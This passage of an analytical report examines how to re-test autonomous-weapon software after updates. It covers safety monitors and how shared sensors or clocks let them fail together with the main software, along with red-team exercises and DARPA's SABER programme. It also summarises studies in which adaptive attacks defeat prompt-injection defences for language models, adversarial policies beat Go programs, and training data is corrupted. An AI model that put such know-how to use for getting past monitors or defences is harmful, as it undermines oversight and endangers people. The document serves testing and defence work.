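The programme manager told Defense News that the purpose was to show that the team could test AI pilots safely in air combat. Officials would not say how often the AI beat the human pilot, and the published figures include no failure rate for the safety system. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Its flights are therefore good evidence that separate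 limits can speed up changes to flying software, but almost no evidence about changes to software that identifies targets.

Later flights tested the limits themselves. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a safety filter on the X-62A and had a human pilot try to break its limits on altitude, area and g-force. Their filter blends two commands instead of switching between them:

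command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from a limit and approaches 1 near it. This makes steering smooth but would not suit a trigger, because a gun cannot partly fire.

The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and area limits but exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded differently from the filter's simplified model. A pilot would hardly notice this, but the example gun must never fire outside its sector. A similar overshoot by its barrel would be a failure unless the designers had left a margin.

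### Exchanging software on uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Replacing the autonomy package on one is about the largest update a monitor could have to handle, because almost all the complex software changes at once. The X-62A flights showed that developers can make such a change for flying and manoeuvring, with a pilot on board as a last resort. The separate limits matter more on an uncrewed jet because it has no pilot to take over.

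Trials in 2026 have moved towards realistic missions. In September the aircraft were preparing for the Emerald Flag exercise, which Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* describes as advancing their autonomy software. In October an F-22 pilot controlled one from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). Another model has since fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

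A shot at a digital target can show that the firing command works and the missile leaves the bay safely, but not whether the software would tell an enemy fighter from an airliner. If the Air Force replaced the autonomy package after such a shot, the evidence about the bay and the missile would mostly carry over, provided the new package released the weapon at similar speeds and angles. Testers would have to collect evidence about choosing targets again for each package.

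### What a monitor cannot check

Monitors work well for safety functions that depend on a few measurable numbers. Area, altitude and time limits are simple comparisons, and so is a check that the operator approved this particular target within the last minute.

Such a comparison cannot establish whether the software has identified the target correctly or whether the target is lawful. A monitor that recognised helicopters reliably would need its own classifier, with the same kinds of error as the main one. The lawfulness of an attack can also depend on who is nearby and how important the target is. *Certified Control* states that a monitor deserves trust only if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. Checking that the gun stays inside its sector is not sufficient, because a rescue helicopter may also be in the sector.

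Simple checks can still catch some identification errors. The gun's monitor could block fire at anything that broadcasts a civil transponder signal or is longer than five metres. That would protect most helicopters whatever the classifier did, but not a small friendly drone with no transponder. A retrained classifier would therefore still need the same tests on friendly drones as without the monitor.

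The safe action can also be dangerous, since holding fire may leave the base undefended. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a monitor where a simple controller is enough, because the monitor adds cost and parts that can fail.

### When one in 100,000 is really one in 2,000

Suppose the munition's main software commands it to leave the marked area in 1 mission in 100, and the monitor misses 1 such command in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one breach in 100,000 missions.

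A monitor reduces testing because testers can measure separately how often the main software attempts a breach and how often the monitor fails to stop one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software attempts a breach in fewer than 1 in 100 missions, they need 299 missions without an attempt. To show with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, they need 2,995 attempts, all stopped. That is about 3,300 trials, compared with about 300,000 to show directly that fewer than 1 in 100,000 missions end in a breach. After an update to the main software, testers might have to repeat only the 299 missions.

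But the multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main software fails. That is doubtful in the simplest Simplex designs. In the version that *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes, both controllers receive the same sensor data. Suppose the munition's only navigation receiver gives a badly wrong position in 1 mission in 2,000. The main software then flies the munition out of the area while the reported position is still inside it, and the monitor, using the same position, does nothing.

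| Cause of the attempted breach | Attempts per 100,000 missions | Share the monitor misses | Breaches per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position from the shared receiver | 50 | All | 50 |
| Anything else | 950 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | About 1 in 20 | About 51 |

The main software still attempts a breach in 1 mission in 100, but the real breach rate is about 1 in 1,960, roughly fifty times the rate calculated by multiplication. Testers who gave the monitor correct positions would never have seen the problem.

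A shared clock has the same effect on a time limit. If an update to the timekeeping library makes the clock run slow, the main software keeps searching after its authorised period, and the monitor also calculates that time remains. A wrong coordinate in a shared boundary file would cause the same error in both programs. Giving the monitor its own clock and a second way to measure position makes joint failures rarer, but both position sensors may still fail in the same conditions. Testers should feed the same false position or time to both programs and count the result as a failure of the whole system.

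An update can also raise the overall breach rate without affecting the monitor. If the new main software attempts a breach in 1 mission in 10, the calculated rate rises to 1 in 10,000, even if the monitor's failures are completely independent of the main software's.

### What to re-check in the monitor after each update

Suppose an update raises the munition's speed from 50 to 60 metres per second, and its monitor triggers a turn at a fixed threshold of 300 metres from the boundary. The turning radius is now 367 metres, and the munition travels another 30 metres during the half-second reaction time. It would cross the boundary by almost 100 metres, even though the update did not change the monitor.

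ASTM's requirements on timing, coverage, switching and component failures are a good basis for a list of checks, but testers would need to add checks on independence and on ways to bypass the monitor.

| What to check | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The monitor is unchanged | Compare its code, limits and partition settings with the approved baseline |
| Its inputs mean the same as before | Check units, update rates and accuracy, then send missing, frozen and impossible values |
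| It still acts in time | Measure from the first sign of a breach to the end of the recovery, on the real computer under the heaviest load |
| Its threshold is still early enough | Recalculate it for the new speeds, weights and manoeuvres |
| It covers every new operating state | Confirm that a monitor and a workable recovery exist in each one |
| Switching still works | Trigger it from every state and look for sudden movements or rapid switching back and forth |
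| Nothing bypasses it | Trace every route by which the new software can steer or fire |
| It does not share new points of failure | Look for any sensor, clock, library or data file that both programs now use |
| Its own failure is safe | Stop the monitor, the backup program and the switch in turn |
| It does not intervene too often | Count false alarms and attempted breaches, and compare both with the old version |

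If developers change the monitor itself, even by moving one threshold, testers should repeat its full set of tests.

Testers can cover several rows at once by replacing the main software with a program written to try to break every limit, much as the pilot did on the X-62A. They should run this program on the updated weapon at its new top speed and with the processor fully loaded. They also need to run the real new software to find out how often it makes the weapon try to break a limit.

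## Testing against an adversary who adapts

A program written to break every limit only roughly imitates an enemy. Real enemies use countermeasures, which are any actions meant to make a weapon fail, and change them as they see what works. The US directive calls for confidence that weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries", but the usual calculations of how many trials are enough assume that failures happen by chance.

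The example gun could mishandle one combination of conditions that comes up by chance in 1 encounter in 10,000. It would still easily meet its limit of 1 failure in 1,000, and it would probably complete all 2,995 trials without revealing the fault. But an enemy who discovers the combination can create it in every attack and make the gun fail every time. Every other gun with the same software has the same fault, so they could all fail at the same time.

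A system's strong average performance may not reveal a weakness that an adversary can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The attacking programs won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo, although amateur players could beat them. Training them took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

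### Classes of countermeasure

Enemies can interfere with a weapon in many ways, but most fall into six classes. The table lists a question about the gun for each class.

| Class | What the enemy does | What testers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out signals that the weapon or its operator needs | Does the gun hold fire if it loses its console link? |
| Spoofing | Sends false signals that look genuine | Does the gun notice when two sensors disagree? |
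| Decoys | Presents false targets | How often does the gun shoot at them? |
| Concealment | Makes real targets hard to detect or recognise | How many hostile drones get past? |
| Cyber intrusion | Gets into the weapon's computers, networks or suppliers | Does the gun detect altered software or settings? |
| Corrupted training data | Gets misleading examples into the data used for retraining | Does the new classifier make errors that follow a pattern? |

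Corrupted training data is a particular problem for re-testing because every retraining gives the enemy another chance to introduce misleading examples. Many of the images that developers collect to retrain the gun show the enemy's drones, in places where the enemy can influence what the camera sees. If testers take their scenes from the same collection, the test set may contain the misleading examples too, and the new version will pass. Some test scenes should therefore come from a separate source.

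### Average and worst-case scores

Testers try the gun against jamming in 70 per cent of the trials, decoys in 20 per cent and spoofing in 10 per cent, because the enemy has used these countermeasures in roughly those proportions so far. A trial counts as correct if the gun shoots down the hostile drones and nothing else. Developers then produce an update that copes better with spoofing.

| Countermeasure | Share of trials | Old version correct | New version correct |
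|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Decoys | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Spoofing | 10% | 60% | 85% |
| **Average for this mix** | | **90.5%** | **82.5%** |
| **Worst case** | | **60%** | **80%** |

The old version's average is (0.7 × 95) + (0.2 × 90) + (0.1 × 60) = 90.5 per cent. But an enemy who learns that spoofing works will use it every time, and the gun will be right in only 60 per cent of encounters. Against the new version, the enemy's best choice is jamming, and the gun is right 80 per cent of the time. The update lowers the average by 8 points and raises the worst case by 20.

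Which version is better depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. The old version does better by 8 points while the enemy keeps to the old mix of attacks, but the new one does better by 20 once the enemy has settled on the best countermeasure to whichever version it faces. Over a year, the old version would do better only if the enemy took more than about eight and a half months to switch. A partial change can also favour the new version, which has the higher average if decoys stay at 20 per cent of attacks and spoofing exceeds 30 per cent.

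So the new version should usually pass, as long as its extra failures under jamming are missed drones, not unintended engagements. If 2 of its 20 failures per 100 jamming trials were shots at friendly drones, and the old version had made no such mistake, the update would have degraded a safety function, and a better worst case against hostile drones would not make up for that. Even without that problem, testers should ask the developers whether they can recover some of the lost performance under jamming before release.

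The army could also keep both versions in service. If it loaded the old version on one gun in eight, and the enemy could not tell which guns had it, the gun's average would be at least 81.9 per cent whatever the enemy did. That is less than two points better than using the new version alone, a gain that hardly seems to justify maintaining and testing two versions. The gain could be larger with other numbers.

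Someone can always imagine a countermeasure that defeats a weapon completely, so testers using worst-case scores need to limit which countermeasures they include. The directive's wording, "realistic and practicable countermeasures", sets a sensible limit. Leaving a countermeasure off the list can raise the score without improving the weapon, so somebody outside the programme should approve the list.

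Chance also affects the lowest of many scores more than an average. If the gun were right 85 per cent of the time against each of 20 countermeasures, and testers ran 20 trials with each, the lowest score would typically be about 69 per cent by chance alone. Testers should repeat the apparent worst case with new trials before they reject a version because of it.

Testers also need to divide their trials differently. A test of 100 trials in the original mix includes only ten with spoofing, and six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 26 to 88 per cent. With the usual statistical settings, each version needs about 46 spoofing trials to detect a change from 60 to 85 per cent, and about 72 jamming trials to detect a change from 95 to 80 per cent.

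### Defences that passed fixed tests

The best physical evidence comes from software that detects people in pictures. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers with a printed pattern meant to hide the wearer, and filmed two people turning in circles while wearing them. An undefended detector missed the wearer in 96 per cent of the images. The researchers then added nine published defences, one at a time. Such defences had worked well in earlier tests against smaller patches, printed or digital, but with each of the nine, the detector still missed the wearer in more than 64 per cent of images.

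For one of the nine defences, the researchers also used digital images to compare patterns made with and without knowledge of the defence. The defended detector kept a standard accuracy score above 60 per cent against patterns made for the undefended detector. The defence gave no significant benefit against the strongest pattern made with knowledge of it. It would therefore have passed a test that used only the first kind of pattern.

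Physical tests of this kind are rare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences but leaves patterns printed on clothes or cars for future work. Zhang and colleagues also counted only missed people, so their results don't show how often a countermeasure makes software attack the wrong thing.

Language models have had far more adaptive testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against people who try to misuse or hijack these models. For most of the defences, the developers had reported almost no successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks in a standard test but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones.

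The gap is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the best attack on each defence tested. On one model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones, and on another it rose by 11.5 points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so the fixed test was a poor basis for choosing a defence.

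The reason for the gap also applies to weapons, although the percentages do not, because an enemy cannot send a gun thousands of messages and read its replies. Nasr and colleagues point out that fixed test sets reuse attacks that worked on earlier models, and a weapons programme does the same when it tests an update against last year's decoys.

Go offers a closer parallel to a series of updates. After the first attacks on the Go program KataGo, its developer added similar positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained against the new version, it won 92 per cent of the games. That training took only 8 per cent of the computing used for the defence.

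Tseng and colleagues next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final version of the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers used in its training. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing, beat it in 81 per cent of games. Most of the successful attackers used variations of one trick that human players easily learn to counter. Giving the program more time to search made it harder to beat, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42 per cent of games at the longest search setting.

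The same experiment gives a reason to keep fixed tests. The defended program could still beat attackers from the earliest rounds because its training data included games against them. If an update weakens a weapon's defence against an old countermeasure, as the gun's update did with jamming, an enemy can return to that countermeasure. Only a fixed test against known countermeasures will reliably show that the defence has weakened.

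Some defences hold up against adapted attacks. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a program that guards AI agents cut the success rate of these attacks from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent for one type of risk, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent for another. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a hard-coded limit on which actions a model can authorise, and none of 12 adapted attempts got past it. Twelve attempts are weak evidence, but the researchers also checked the limit in every case. This result supports using separate safety limits for weapons too, as long as the enemy cannot feed false positions or times to the monitor.

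### Running an opposing-team exercise

Testing an update against an enemy who adapts requires a group of people to play the enemy, which armed forces call a red team. The team should be independent. Its members should not have built the update, and they should report to someone who does not benefit from its release. Developers have usually already prepared for the behavior they expect from an enemy.

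The team should know what changed in the new version, and ideally have a copy to experiment with. The enemy will not get the release notes, but the team needs this advantage because it may have only a week, while the enemy has months to study the weapon and may capture one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows how to define such an opponent precisely. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its decision rules, but has no access to the model's parameters and gets at most ten rounds of attempts.

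The exercise is worth running both against a team that can only watch the gun and against a team with full knowledge of it. If the gun is right 85 per cent of the time against the first and 60 per cent against the second, much of its performance depends on secrecy, which the enemy could break by capturing a single gun.

In a scripted test, the team might jam the radar for five minutes at ten o'clock. In free play, the team decides when to jam, what to combine with jamming and when to do nothing, within the test range's safety rules. The weapon's crew should not know the plan, because an operator who expects a trick is more likely to catch it. The drawback of free play is that no two runs are alike, so the old and new versions do not face the same attacks. Testers can record the attacks that worked best, repeat them against both versions and add them to the fixed tests.

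The team also needs time between rounds to study the results and try something else. If the gun scores 92, 84, 71 and 70 per cent in four rounds, a test that stopped after the first would have overrated it by more than 20 points. Testers can have some confidence in the last figure because the score has nearly stopped falling. If the score is still dropping quickly when testing ends, they should treat the final figure as an upper limit. When developers correct a weakness between rounds, they create another version, and the count of rounds starts again.

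Some scenarios should stay hidden from the developers throughout, as some of the classifier's test scenes do, or the developers may fix only the attacks they have seen. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of software repairs, uses a scoring rule that guards against this. The attacker sees each repair before trying to get around it, and the defender wins only if the repaired program builds, is secure and still does its job. The researchers also check whether a different attack succeeds once the original one stops working. For the gun, testers would try other forms of spoofing after an update meant to defeat spoofing.

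Testers should score mission failures and unintended engagements separately, because an enemy may want either. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent foreign manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". The countermeasure that lets the most hostile drones through may never make the gun shoot a friendly one, while a different countermeasure may often cause friendly fire but barely affect the gun's success against hostile drones. A team that gets credit only for stopping the weapon has no reason to look for countermeasures that cause friendly fire. In some rounds, the team's only task should be to make the gun select a friendly drone, in simulation or with the gun unloaded.

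Software can also play the enemy. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes planned wargames in which US service members would face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations that include drone swarms. An AI opponent could try thousands of variations against a new software version overnight. It will also exploit mistakes in the simulator, so testers should confirm the most damaging weaknesses it finds with real equipment before they reject an update.

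### DARPA's SABER programme

In the United States, testing against an adversary who adapts is well established for computer networks but new for battlefield AI. Cyber testers first look for weaknesses together with the system's owners and then attack it as an enemy would. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Nathaniel Bastian (2025) said that operational red-teaming of military AI "does not exist". Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER for DARPA, added that the Defense Department had no test ground for AI red teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. He was making the case for his own programme, but a weapons programme that wanted such a team in 2025 would have had to assemble one.

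Researchers have known for years how to fool AI in the laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, they have mostly tested these attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, so the risk to fielded systems is "largely unknown". Dust, movement and distance may defeat an attack that works in a laboratory, but an enemy can combine several methods that researchers have tried only one at a time.

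SABER is meant to build a red team to serve as an example for others, and to set it against existing vehicles. Bastian's plan has a nine-month exercise with a self-driving ground vehicle, followed by another with a small helicopter-type drone. Each includes experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The plan marks eight vulnerable points where the team can interfere, from the surroundings and sensors to the stored data and the AI model itself. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". The operational test office is one of the programme's partners.

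SABER's rules match much of the practice described above. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the team attacks with four levels of knowledge, from full access to almost none. The team learns from each assessment but has no back-and-forth with the people who run the vehicle. It shares its findings with them, although improving their defences is outside the programme.

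SABER scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 ÷ (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable, and the three θ values are weights that add up to one. If an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 5 kilometres per hour, P is 0.25. If T is 0.5, C is 0.6 and the weights are equal, R is then about 2.2. The team is supposed to raise R by 40 per cent between the first experiment and the fourth.

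Including time and cost makes sense because a cheap, quick attack is more dangerous than one that takes a laboratory a year. But the team can raise its score without finding a worse weakness. In this example, cutting T from 0.5 to 0.2 raises R by 29 per cent, even though the vehicle slows no more than before. The published measures, average speed for the ground vehicle and mission success for the drone, also do not distinguish a failed mission from an attack on the wrong target. A weapons programme using this formula would need to add a count of unintended engagements.

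No exercise results were public by early December 2026. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. If it runs its full term, that work will end in about May 2028. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports another contract, worth $3.9 million. The exercises are classified as secret, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may never see detailed results.

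### When only the enemy has changed

A new countermeasure can require a re-test even if the software hasn't changed, because the directive also requires monitoring of the weapon's surroundings. Under the Department of Defense's review guidelines, senior officials must verify before fielding that someone is monitoring changes in the environment, the data the weapon receives and how troops use it.

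By contrast, the rule on repeating the senior review covers only modified versions of an approved weapon. An unmodified gun that faces a new kind of spoofing therefore needs testing but, on a plain reading, no new approval. If developers modify the gun to resist the spoofing, it may need both.

Some changes in enemy behaviour do not call for new trials. If the enemy in the earlier example switches from jamming to spoofing, testers already know that the old version is right only 60 per cent of the time against spoofing. Commanders need to decide whether to keep using the gun, and more trials would only delay that decision. This is a good reason to report results for each countermeasure, since commanders could not work out from an average of 90.5 per cent how the gun performs against spoofing.

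A re-test is necessary when the old results no longer show how well the weapon would perform against the enemy. The clearest case is a countermeasure unlike any in the test set. A re-test is necessary too if a weapon is captured or its software is stolen, because tests against a poorly informed opponent then no longer represent the enemy. An unexplained drop in performance is also a reason to re-test. If the gun normally succeeds in 90 per cent of engagements, the chance of 14 or fewer successes in 20 is only about 1 per cent, so that result should prompt an investigation.

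In a war like the one in Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their countermeasures, testers could not run a full exercise for every report of a new one. They can start by running the current software version against an imitation of the countermeasure, checking first for unintended engagements. If the weapon still works as intended, they add the countermeasure to the fixed tests and change nothing else. If it does not, commanders may have to restrict the weapon's use until developers have an update, which then needs its own re-test.

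### What opposing teams miss

An opposing team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains. If the team attacks the gun 2,995 times without success, testers cannot use the formula for failure-free trials to conclude that an enemy would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The formula requires a representative sample of future attacks, and the team tried only those its members thought of. In the Go experiments, one attacker beat a defended program in 91 per cent of games with a trick unrelated to the one the program's developer had guarded against. A useful report therefore states what the team tried, how much it knew, how long it had and how much effort each success took.

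The team may also be a poor imitation of the enemy. Its members usually trained in the same armed forces as the weapon's crew, and they may lack the enemy's equipment or patience. A weak team can pass a bad update, while a team with unrealistic access can block a good one over a weakness that no enemy could exploit, leaving troops with an older, worse version. Mixing people and methods helps. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, and the human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those in which all the fixed attacks had failed. SABER combines contractors with different skills into one team.

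Testing can also help the enemy. Anyone who can observe a range may learn how the new version reacts to jamming before it enters service, and may infer from repeated trials with one kind of decoy that the weapon has trouble with it. An enemy who captures the new version can also compare it with the old one to find the weakness that the developers corrected, which puts weapons without the update in more danger. Testers can do the most revealing work in simulation or in shielded buildings, and use a small number of live trials to check the results.

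Secrecy also means that fewer people can notice if a team was weak or if someone removed an awkward countermeasure from the list. At least one reviewer from outside the programme should have clearance to see the full results, including the attacks that worked.

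## Urgent updates in wartime

When an enemy finds a working countermeasure, the old software keeps failing while testers check the new version. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires both quick reprogramming and tests after every change. But the Department of Defense sets no time limit for reprogramming and gives commanders no rule for when there isn't time for both. Its waiver for urgent military need does not remove the testing requirement.

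The two aims overlap, since a gun that has started firing on friendly drones also needs its correction quickly. But a programme can easily understate its reprogramming time by counting only the retraining. If developers retrain a classifier in six hours and the re-test takes six days, the weapon's reprogramming time is more than six days. The count should also include delivery, which caused most of the delay to the Patriot correction of 1991.

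### The case for speed and the case for testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in an AI strategy of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," he wrote. Alignment here means roughly that an AI system does what its users intend. He wants troops to try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. On this view, waiting for a test is itself risky, because soldiers have to rely on a failing weapon in the meantime.

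*The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues for testing, calling for "renewed discipline" and suggesting that ensuring trust in software-driven systems may prove "the hardest battle of all". It does not recommend that the Pentagon slow down. One of its proposals would save time without dropping any tests, by letting validated results from developmental tests count towards operational findings earlier.

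A mistaken shot can lead to an airspace closure even when nobody is hurt. On 9 February 2026, US border officers used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss, Texas, to shoot down what they thought were drug-cartel drones. The targets were metallic party balloons, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. People made that mistake, not a software update, so the incident is not evidence of how often updates cause such errors.

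A rough calculation shows why the right balance depends on where the weapon is. Suppose an enemy begins attacking the example gun's base with ten drones a day of a new type. The gun stops two of them, and an update would let it stop nine, so each day of delay lets seven more through. If one in ten of those kills someone, delay causes 0.7 deaths a day. Suppose also that a hurried update has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault, and that a faulty gun would shoot down a helicopter with four people aboard once every ten days. The hurried update would then cause an expected 0.1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.04 deaths a day. Waiting a week to remove that risk completely would lead to 4.9 deaths. The hurried update would take four months to cause that many, and by then the gun would probably need another update.

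If the gun were instead at a base near a civilian airport, far from the war, one such drone would appear each month, and a faulty gun would hit an airliner with 100 people aboard once in 1,000 days. Delaying the update would then lead to about 0.002 expected deaths a day, and installing it untested would lead to 0.01. The deaths expected from a week's delay for testing would be offset in less than two days by the deaths the testing prevents.

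The calculation counts all deaths equally, though an army may reasonably give more weight to the people it kills by mistake. It also depends on the 10 per cent chance of a fault, which is a guess until the update is tested. Even at the front, a short test can be worth the delay. Waiting an hour leads to about 0.03 more deaths, and if the checks halve the chance of a fault, within a day and a half they prevent as many deaths as the delay caused.

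### How quickly weapons become outdated in Ukraine

The time available for an update depends on how soon the enemy counters the weapon. In written testimony to Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute cited Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell. It hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Patt estimated that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If the same were true of an update to the gun, a one-week re-test would use up half of that period, and a one-day re-test about 7 per cent.

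These figures are more than two years old, and Excalibur is an extreme case because it depended heavily on a single signal, which Russia could jam. Software updates also cannot defeat some countermeasures. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of communicating by radio, and no update to a radio jammer can stop them.

Ukraine tests many weapons by using them in combat. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukrainian forces were losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, units can see within days whether a new version hits more targets. In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, opened front-line trials to foreign manufacturers. A company sends its weapon and trains the users online, and Ukrainian forces then test it and report back.

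Reports from combat units are good evidence of whether a weapon works under real jamming. They are much weaker evidence about rare mistakes, such as targeting 1 in every 1,000 friendly drones, because a unit may see too few encounters or never learn what the weapon hit. Most small attack drones in Ukraine have had a human pilot who chose the target, so a bad update usually only wasted a drone. Relying on unit reports to catch bad updates would be far more dangerous with a gun that selects its own targets.

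### Reprogramming threat data

Air forces have long had to update threat data quickly, because an aircraft that doesn't recognise a new radar signal may not warn its pilot of a missile site. US military doctrine divides the work into four steps. Analysts confirm that an enemy signal has changed. Specialists then work out whether the aircraft's equipment can still handle the signal, and whether to respond with new data, new hardware or different tactics. If they choose new data, engineers write the file and check it in simulation and on a test bench. Finally, units load the file and crews learn what has changed. Changing tactics is often quickest, since a commander can order crews to avoid an area long before a new file is ready.

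American F-35s had this problem near Ukraine in early 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the fighter wing involved, later said an F-35 had failed to identify a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system, although intelligence had reported one there. He thought the SA-20 might have been operating in a mode reserved for war.

The time an update takes depends partly on the laboratory. When the F-35's laboratory practised an urgent change in 2016, the work took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for a mature system, according to the Pentagon's operational test office.

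Testers of a new threat file can focus on which signals the new entries match. Suppose an enemy radar moves from 9.25 to 9.35 gigahertz, and analysts widen its entry in an anti-radar drone's threat file to cover both frequencies. Many ships' navigation radars transmit between 9.3 and 9.5 gigahertz. If the entry relied on frequency alone, the drone could now attack a fishing boat. Testers would miss this if they replayed only the enemy's new signal. They should also replay every friendly, neutral and civilian signal on file, which might take only minutes if the recordings are ready.

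### The Pentagon's 2026 measures

The January strategy treats testing mainly as a source of delay. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. In remarks quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers in testing as operational risks.

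The strategy covers weapons. One of its projects is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and another covers AI agents for work from planning a campaign to carrying out attacks. Its best-known deadline is that troops should have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. That deadline concerns commercial models and would not apply to the gun's classifier. The strategy sets no minimum amount of testing for an update.

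Section 3 of the directive, which requires tests after each change, is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the new board could waive it. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, and it is unclear whether the duty to tell Congress about waivers under the directive would cover a waiver by this board. Federal law requires operational tests of major weapons before full production, but it does little to ensure that later updates are tested.

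The Department of War's September instruction on software, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), gives testing a much larger place. It covers software throughout its life, including software embedded in equipment, so it applies to weapons. It excludes research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. Weapon systems can also use its preferred way of buying software, according to *Software Acquisition*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.

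Under the instruction, teams must test continuously, not only at the end. They must automate as much testing as practical and provide results with every code change. Operational testers must accept automated results and in-service data as evidence if these are realistic enough. They must also follow the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), a manual on operational testing that covers embedded software. For software that uses AI, teams must set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

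This approach would suit the gun's 340 simulated tests, which a computer can repeat after every change. But the instruction also tells teams to release working software often and use feedback to refine what it should do. That suits a payroll program, whose errors can be corrected later, but users might discover a fault in the gun only after it has shot down a helicopter. The instruction requires teams to automate their tests in line with existing law and policy, so section 3 should still apply.

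The autumn counter-drone memoranda are the most relevant to the example gun. Hegseth signed the first on 28 September, mainly to speed up the defence of bases and other sites in the United States. Under the memo, officials must treat delays as operational risks, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. It is also meant to cut the time it takes to get permission to operate a system from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already been tested and validated.

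Under the other rules described in *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials should reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".

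A retrained classifier arguably makes the gun a different configuration, in which case the ban on repeat reviews would not apply. If officials decide the configuration is the same, they still have to judge whether the change creates a new risk, and they may not know that without testing it. A sensible reading would treat any change to target selection as material until tests show otherwise. The ban also concerns safety reviews, not the tests section 3 requires, and the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

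Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), it tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported corrections change which lawyers handle the reviews and leave the testing unchanged. Recording the harm from delay is reasonable, because people who die while a software fix waits for approval seldom appear in a test report. But officials who must justify refusals but not approvals have a reason to approve. The same record should also list what testers have not yet checked.

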